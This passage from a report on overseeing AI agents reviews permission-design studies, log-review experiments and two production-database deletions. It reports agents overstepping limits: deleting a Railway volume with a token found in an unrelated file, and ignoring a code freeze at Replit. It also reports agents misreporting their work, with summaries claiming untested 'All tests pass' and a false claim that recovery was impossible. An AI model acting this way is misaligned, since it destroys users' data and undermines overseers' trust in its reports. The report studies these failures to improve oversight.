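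The rules people chose mostly explain this result. People could have settled matters in advance but mostly postponed them. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories.

When prompted, people tended to say yes. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the user, who approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. An audit trail of the day would therefore show that the user had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, or about 90%.

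People with standing rules approved 66.8 percent of the overreach actions in their prompts, compared with 40.3 percent among people who decided case by case. Selection could explain part of this gap, because anyone who strongly objected to an agent reading private messages could choose "never" and see no prompt about it, leaving more permissive people to answer. But selection can't explain the overall result, because the total of 245 includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. For example, 19 of the 35 people with rules let the agent read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who decided case by case.

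Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more for the standing rules group alone because it had fallen behind. The later recruits could have differed from the earlier ones and skewed the comparison, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people from the original random assignment.

### Was the overreach unwanted?

It is harder to tell whether these approvals were mistakes than it was in the invoice experiment, where sending raw rows broke an explicit instruction. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not require it. But users can extend an agent's permission whenever they like, and someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it.

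One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88 percent of people approved it even when they were judging every action. Most of them probably thought the call was helpful. Without it, the approval rates fall to 32 percent for case-by-case approval and 61 percent for standing rules, so the designs still differ.

There is also some evidence that people approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. Among the prompts that "ask" rules produced, 56 concerned overreaching actions that the person had said the assistant should never take. People approved 24 of these. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have answered carelessly, but the study can't distinguish the two.

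Yan also can't explain why people with standing rules approved more. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. They reported feeling in control, but so did people in the other two groups, and none of the ratings differed reliably between designs. A user's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to how much a permission system protects them.

The very broad categories help explain why people chose "ask", so it would be unfair to conclude that they were indecisive. "Send or publish information" covered both replying to a dinner invitation and announcing publicly that the user was travelling, so "allow" would have been too loose and "never" too strict. The "never" rules that people did choose blocked 11 actions the tasks required. But broad categories aren't the whole explanation. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule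 would have blocked no legitimate action, yet 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance that no legitimate request would come.

Yan suggests that tools could help people write narrower rules. After a user approves several messages to the same colleague, for example, the tool might offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about everyone else. This conflicts somewhat with the warning in *Let the Agent Do It?* against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Having the user confirm the new rule would help, but the confirmation is one more prompt that a tired person can approve without reading.

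For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. This avoids asking for a decision each time, but it wouldn't help with a public post that other people have already read.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found a similar weakness at the moment of decision. They compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected those actions once they were visible. Plan-based strategies led to fewer problematic actions but did not improve people's interventions as much. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule similarly reduced exposure to problematic actions, whereas an "ask" rule relied entirely on the person to intervene.

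### Automated review with a person behind it

In Yan's study, automated review blocked slightly less overreach than case-by-case approval, 53.9 percent against 59.7 percent. Yan gives no interval for this comparison, but the intervals for the other two comparisons extend 11 or 12 points in each direction, so a six-point gap could easily be due to chance. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, however, the classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than people did.

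These results conflict less than they appear to, because Claude Code's classifier can refuse an action by itself, while Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the user. Yan's model referred all seven overreach actions, and people approved 142 of the 308 resulting requests. Every failure in this group came from a person approving an action the model had referred to them.

If the model could have blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions: booking the airport ride, moving a promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Seven correct decisions are too few to show how reliable the model is, especially as Yan ran it once per action and used the same answers for everyone. Still, in both studies the model singled out more of the problem actions than people refused.

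People did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, where they blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- Yan's participants had no job except to supervise the assistant. Anthropic's testers were doing coding work, and the prompts interrupted it.
- Overreach made up 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study. Each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 harmless prompts.
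- Yan described actions in everyday language, and the risks were familiar ones such as spending money or losing privacy. The testers had to recognise danger in the text of a command.

The number of prompts can't be the main reason, since Anthropic's testers did almost as badly early in a session. The difference in professional background also explains less than it might seem to, since people who work with software aren't necessarily better at judging commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' own reports, found no association between how carefully they generally review code and how often they approve an agent's actions without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without looking closely. Inspecting the exact changes to a file was an exception, perhaps because it gives the developer something concrete to check.

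Yan's results also bear on whether people examine prompts more carefully when software filters out the easy ones. People in the automated review group spent an average of 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for those who saw all 18. The extra time may only reflect the harder mix of requests, since 7 of their 10 prompts concerned overreach, and it didn't lead them to refuse more overreach. Yan had told them that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, and they allowed the doubtful actions nearly half the time.

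### From a user's wishes to an enforced rule

In both experiments, someone had already put the user's wishes into a form software could apply. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed how 21 proposed systems do this and tested five commercial agents for comparison. They separate three stages: how users state their permissions, how the system derives its internal rules from those statements, and how it enforces the rules while the agent works.

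The July 2026 survey predates both experiments, but its categories fit them. The counts for the proposals in the table overlap because some systems use more than one method.

| Stage | Ledger | Standing rules | The 21 proposals | Five commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating permissions | A restriction in plain language, given with the task | Three options for each of four categories | Plain language in 6, fixed options in 5, no user statement in 5 | Fixed options in 4, none in ChatGPT's agent mode |
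| Deriving rules | The experiment starts from a prepared policy | The user's choice applies directly, but a model sorts tools into categories | Direct use of the user's settings in 9, AI prediction in 7, AI translation in 4 | Internal rules are not public |
| Enforcing rules | A person decides, and the monitor can also block | Software applies the rule, and a person answers if it is "ask" | Automatic checks without AI in 12, decisions by the user in 3 | Decisions by the user in 4, with some AI review in Claude and Codex |

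Users don't see the middle stage, so it is easy to overlook. A rule such as "never delete anything" is simple to choose, but to enforce it, the software must know which tools delete things. Yan built a prototype in which a language model reads each tool's name and description and assigns it to categories. In a simulation of "never" rules, the prototype failed to block 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11 percent but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. In practice, users would face such errors even with a well-chosen rule, but the participants in the experiment didn't, because Yan had fixed and checked the categories beforehand.

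Michael and Roesner found that the 21 proposals have three main aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None fully achieves all three. For example, rules in plain language take little effort to write, but usually need a model to interpret them, and the model can misread the user or follow an attacker's instructions. Only six of the systems clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. Two others learn from each decision to allow or deny an action, and users can't prevent or reverse this learning, which would be a serious flaw if the decision was careless.

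Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in May and June 2026, mostly by connecting them to a Gmail account or a folder and trying each setting. They found the companies usually made users choose between frequent prompts and automated review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

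Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke access to a folder within the app for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it if the user went back to it.

In the most troubling case, Michael and Roesner set the creation of email drafts in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. A technical log in the browser recorded that the action needed no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, since the user can delete it before anyone else reads it. But the setting implied that a person would decide, when a model sometimes did, and the user could prevent this only by blocking or disconnecting the tool.

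Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was more open about its automated review, which was off by default and had its own setting. But once users turned it on, it covered every tool in the session. According to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, users still have to enable automated review in the desktop app's settings before they can select it. OpenAI recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Under that setting, Codex edits files in its workspace and runs routine commands without asking, but asks before it uses the internet or goes outside the workspace.

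Anthropic has moved the other way since the survey. On 22 October, it announced that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change extends automated review beyond coding to people more like Yan's participants.

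## Magentic-UI: whether people can find errors in an agent's activity log

When software approves most of an agent's actions, people have to find the mistakes it lets through, usually afterwards, from the result and the activity log. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington tested how well people do this with Magentic-UI, an agent designed to let users see and control its work.

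### What the screen offers

Magentic-UI, one of the eleven agents that Liang and colleagues reviewed, is a research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It first writes a plan in plain language. The user can add, delete or reword steps, and must accept the plan before work starts. During the task, half of the screen describes each action and the other half shows the agent's browser. The user can pause the agent, type a correction or take over the browser. In an example from *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the booking link in the plan, picks a different seat in the browser and approves the booking.

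When the agent finishes a step of the plan, the software folds that step's actions under a heading so they don't fill the screen. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The task ends with a final answer, which the user can check by unfolding the steps or asking follow-up questions.

According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the agent asks for approval before potentially irreversible actions, such as closing a tab or clicking a button with side effects. Users can also require approval for every action. The screen offers less help once something goes wrong. Several people in the later studies wanted to go back to the step with the error, change it and continue from there, which would require a checkpoint.

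Microsoft Research tested how much a user's involvement helps Magentic-UI by having a language model play the user. Magentic-UI completed 30.3 percent of 162 test questions on its own, and 51.9 percent with help from a simulated user that had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. This shows that good advice helps the agent, but a real user often has no such plan and has to notice that something is wrong before giving any advice.

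The studies of error-finding used the original Magentic-UI. Microsoft has since released a successor, described in *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, that also works with files on the user's computer.

### Errors people missed while the agent worked

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* covers three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm who had used AI agents before. In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as people might when they leave an agent working in the background. The researchers then checked what each person and the agent had produced together:

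| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

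The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also used ticket prices for people from outside Washington state. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

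In some of these failures, therefore, people saw the error but did not fix it. In other cases, people had doubts but didn't act on them. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". Another received five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was probably good enough, which may be sensible for recipes.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the log only if something seemed wrong. People can catch absurd answers this way, but they can miss plausible errors, such as a saving calculated from an invented ticket price.

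### Three ways to shorten the log

Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter versions for the second study:

- The *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* design is a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots.
- The *specification* lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent met. Below it is a list of assumptions, such as that the family will not bring guests to the museum.

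Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, saw completed tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as the right response for some tasks.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
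| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification did best, but this is weak evidence that it is the better design. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each design came with different tasks, so the specification may have had the easier ones. People also spent longer with it and went back to the full log more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design), and this extra reading may explain some of its advantage.

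On average, participants liked the specification best and the full log least. But those who also ranked the designs by how well they would support checking put the full log first, because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". This is a poor reason to accept an answer, because a reasonable process often leads to a wrong one.

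In the aquarium task, for example, a sensible plan is to find the daily prices, multiply them by four visits and subtract the price of the passes. The agent can follow this plan and still get the wrong answer if it guesses one of the prices. A flowchart would show the same box for looking up prices whether the agent found them all or guessed one.

Sensible-looking steps are evidence of a right answer only if they are more common in successful runs than in failed ones. If the steps look sensible in 95 percent of runs that end in a right answer and 90 percent of those that end in a wrong one, seeing them should raise a reader's confidence from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. Steps that look wrong are much stronger evidence that the answer is wrong. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required.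 Removing the process from the screen would hide such mistakes, and several participants felt lost when the specification separated the agent's findings from the order in which it had made them.

The full log contains more of the detail that people need, but the crucial line may be one of dozens, most of them routine. A short summary is quicker to read but may omit that line. Neither clearly shows what the agent failed to do. In most of the wrong tuna lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. A list of completed actions doesn't record that omission. One participant in the third study said of the agent's searches, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

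The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had a related complaint about following an agent's reasoning as it works. One said watching too closely turned him from a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### Listing requirements and assumptions

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant line of the log and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. One participant liked seeing straight away that the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when other breeds were possible.

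Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI log. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The researchers compared the designs using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. They treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

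| | Ordinary log | New design | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

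The small gain in accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that it came from rejecting fewer right answers rather than from finding more errors. People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, but they rejected two right answers with the ordinary log and none with the new design.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new design, this difference disappeared.

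The green ticks may be part of the explanation. The researchers marked the requirements by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. One participant complained that the ticks made the system look completely certain. The approval screens in the invoice experiment relied on recorded events rather than the agent's account.

Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. This could leave them feeling they had been thorough.

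All of these effects are uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence after a missed error almost does. The confidence comparison rests on 11 judgements with each design, and several may come from the same person. All the participants came from one company. No working software produced the requirements, assumptions or highlights, and an automated version would make mistakes of its own.

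The setting may also have made both designs look more effective than they are. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves. Several said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life, since the point of using an agent is to avoid doing the task.

### The same confidence among people checking code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar pattern in programming. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short tasks each. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

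They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

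In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of these they didn't recognise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. A more detailed log would not have helped someone who already had the evidence on the screen.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how many defects people would find in other code.

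### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent work, unlike reading its log later, gives a person the chance to stop it before any harm occurs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this kind of supervision on 16 websites they built. Each site had one dark pattern, a design that tricks or pressures people into choices such as sharing data or buying an extra item. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight.

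Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that people avoided the trick more often when supervising in only 10. In two tasks they avoided it less often, and in the other four everyone avoided it either way. Some of the gains were large. When a harmful setting was selected in advance, for example, 33 percent of people avoided the trick when working alone and 80 percent when supervising.

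Some of this improvement probably came from the agent. In the researchers' earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those five tasks, 25 to 82 percent of supervising participants avoided the trick, depending on the task. The study therefore shows that people often did better with Operator than alone, but not that their supervision made Operator much safer.

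Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of tasks they did alone. When supervising, they tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

The screen showed a written account of the agent's work beside the browser, much like Magentic-UI. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, such as whether it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Guessing left them less attention for the website.

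Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms but wanted to make important choices themselves, especially about money. They became frustrated when Operator chose between several reasonable options without asking. The study may exaggerate this loss of control, because participants watched a recording that they could only pause, continue or skip. With the real Operator, they could have taken over the browser.

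### Whether the log is true

Even a careful reader can be misled if the log is wrong. The harness records the tool calls, but the model writes the descriptions and the final summary, the parts people are most likely to read.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final summaries with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. On average, a summary referred to 9.4 percent of the actions in its session. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

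These figures sound worse than they are because each claim in a summary could match at most one action. "Updated the billing code" would count as one action even if it described ten edits. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims, and no readable summary could score well on this measure. The measure does show how much a person misses by reading only the summary, but not whether the missing actions matter.

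Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether summaries describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P) - \mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

where $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the agent's actual work.

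The median was exactly zero, so reports in general didn't resemble the plan more than the work. But the value rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and in the sessions where they departed furthest, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more.

Part of this correlation comes from the formula. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, any steps the report shares with the plan also appear in the log, so the value can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. Departing from the plan doesn't guarantee a positive value, however, so the result still gives some reason to distrust a tidy summary and rely on the log instead when the agent changed course.

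Some summaries contained claims that the log did not support. One included the claim "All tests pass", although the agent had searched the test files but never run a test. Others described sending changes to a shared server or creating a pull request when the log contained no such action.

It is unclear how common this is. An automated check classed 35.3 percent of claims as unsupported, but it agreed with a human reader on only 56 percent of a sample of 99. When they differed, the check usually rated the agent's claims as better supported than the human reader did, and the researchers draw no conclusion from the 35.3 percent figure. The study covers only coding agents, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of summaries from web agents such as Magentic-UI.

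Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could mark claims about results when the log contains no action that checked them. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning unless the agent had run the tests. The pizza order would be harder to check, because a record of three clicks on "add to cart" can be accurate while the cart holds two items. The software would have to read the cart itself. An agent can also leave damage out of its summary because it didn't detect it, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found with coding agents.

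## Two production databases deleted by coding agents

In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted two production databases, the live databases that applications and their customers rely on. Both owners recovered their data, but each at first believed it was gone. One agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible. In the other case, the hosting company's dashboard no longer showed the backups.

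### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, which runs other companies' software on its servers. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X.

The agent came from the coding company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that lets a program log in, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent one request to Railway's application programming interface (API),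 through which programs give Railway instructions, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

The request contained the word `volumeDelete` and an ID, but nothing to indicate that the volume was in production. A permission prompt showing this command would also have left that out. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

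Sources differ on the date, but Friday 24 April is more likely than Saturday. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April, and Crane also writes of a Friday afternoon. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, implies Saturday, the day Crane published his post.

Railway confirms what happened on its own servers. In the company's published account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and agrees that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway could not have seen why the agent sent the request, so the only evidence on that point comes from Crane and the agent.

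### Why the "confession" explains little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* was more cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot.

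The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question from someone who plainly thought it had done something wrong. By then the conversation probably contained the rules, the command and the result, which is enough to compose a plausible explanation whatever had led to the command. The reply would read much the same whether the agent had assumed that the volume belonged to the test environment or had never considered which environment it was in.

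The confession is better evidence of the agent's instructions than of why it deleted the database. One rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a version control program, unless the user asks for them. Crane says the rules it cites match Cursor's instructions and his own, so a written prohibition was probably in place and did not prevent the deletion. To learn why, an investigator would need the activity log from before the request, and ideally would rerun the task many times with the rules or the credentials changed. Crane's post includes the command and the confession, but not that log.

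### Two ways to delete the same volume

If someone had deleted this volume through Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* described the process before the incident. The dashboard first holds the deletion as a staged change. When the user applies it, Railway checks that they are an administrator and asks for a second login factor if they have set one up. It then schedules the deletion and emails the administrators. Anyone with the right access can cancel during the 48 hours, after which Railway destroys the data.

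The API request skipped all of this. The dashboard runs on the same API, according to Railway's *Public API* guide, but the dashboard and the agent used different operations, and the agent's had no delay. Railway had disclosed this in *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which warned that the operation would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

Railway's staff also knew that the lack of a recovery window for API deletions could surprise customers. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer wrote on Railway's support forum that they had deleted the wrong volume through the API, and asked whether any copy survived (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee answered that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The thread doesn't record whether the customer got the data back.

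### How the data came back

Crane thought the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the volume itself. His view had some support in Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says instead that the API request also deleted the backup entries attached to the volume, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway separately keeps offsite copies of customers' data in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre.

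About two days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab says which copy the team used.

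Crane tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. In his post he quotes Cooper's reply, but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer on whether recovery was possible. If the restoration took half an hour, most of the delay came from getting the problem to someone who could carry it out. Waghmare and Sufi's condition is that the person undoing an action must have the authority to do so, and Crane could not reach Railway's offsite copies himself.

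Recovering Friday's data also did not fully undo the deletion. PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old backup, so any bookings its customers entered that weekend would have been missing from the recovered data, and someone would have had to merge them in.

### A token for web addresses that could delete databases

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses, and he says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He overstates the problem when he says every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited power, because Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project. Abdelwahab says the PocketOS token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

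A narrower token might not have saved the database, however. Railway's project tokens cover a single environment. A test token could not have touched production, but Crane presumably needed one that could manage the addresses of his live service. A production token could still have reached the production volumes, because Railway's guide lists no way to restrict account, workspace or project tokens to one kind of action. The guide still listed none in December 2026.

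After the incident, Railway promised to reconsider how it presents token scopes. It now tells customers in its *Access groups* guide to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. Its *Guardrails*, a set of policies for larger customers, restrict public addresses, network access and the sources of deployed code, but not deletion.

Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a dedicated server that offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on the user's disk. With this setup, he writes, "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue". That could be true only of an agent that has no other tools. The PocketOS agent could search files and run commands, so it could have bypassed the server and used any token it found.

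Railway later had a similar problem with one of its own credentials. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in October 2026 in which an intruder stole a credential meant only for building customers' software. An internal scheduling system also accepted the credential, which let the intruder read data from other builds, including some customers' secrets. Railway eventually invalidated every user's tokens.

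### Soft delete in practice

Within a week of the deletion, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, attributes the change to the PocketOS case. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, because without them a restored volume would lack its history.

The delay protects against one way of losing data. Wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it, still destroys its backups, according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. The guide advises customers to keep their own copies elsewhere, since only those are sure to survive the deletion of a volume or project. A command run inside the database can also destroy every table while the volume stays in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after such a command, and the accepted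 answer was that the case was very different from PocketOS's.

Soft delete can also be inconvenient. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan could not redeploy a service because the old volume still counted towards their storage limit. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, another customer, alfer-svg (2026), tried six ways to delete a volume because Railway kept reporting success while the volume stayed on the list. One attempt had worked, and the volume was in its 48-hour grace period. Railway would not shorten the wait for either customer. This is sensible, because an agent that could shorten it could also remove the protection, but Railway should at least have marked the volume on the list as scheduled for deletion.

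### Replit: a rollback the agent said did not exist

The earlier incident involved Replit, which provides a coding agent and hosts the applications the agent builds. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was using the agent for "vibe coding", in which a person describes an application and the AI writes the code. According to The Stack (2025), the agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

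Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. He gave eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr's account. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`, a command that typically changes a database's structure, and deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The code freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr found no way to enforce one in Replit. Lemkin also had not realised that development and live use shared one database.

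The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovery. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts from the time, in which he says the agent told him it had destroyed all versions and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. He then writes, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, which may only mean he started the rollback himself. SaaStr's account says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

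Replit's own introductory guide would have corrected the agent. As The Stack pointed out, it already explained that a rollback reverses database changes.

Lemkin called the agent's claim a lie, but a simpler explanation is that the agent didn't know about the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it lacked access to the right internal documentation. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* said that such models predict what "sounds right". After deleting a database, such a model could easily state that everything is lost. Whether or not the agent meant to deceive, users need to check the host's recovery page before believing such a claim. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves the same caution as the PocketOS confession.

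Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, made the agent search Replit's documentation, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent changes nothing. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode amounts to an enforceable freeze. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy. Customers can also restore a production database to a point up to 7 or 28 days earlier, depending on their plan.

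### Who took the blame, and what would have been enough

Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce the protections it advertised, but he blamed Railway more, for the design of its API, tokens and backups. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility for the model. Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, but he admitted that the API lacked the delay and had the API fixed. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. One user who replied to sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, blamed Crane for leaving a production key in "a random file".

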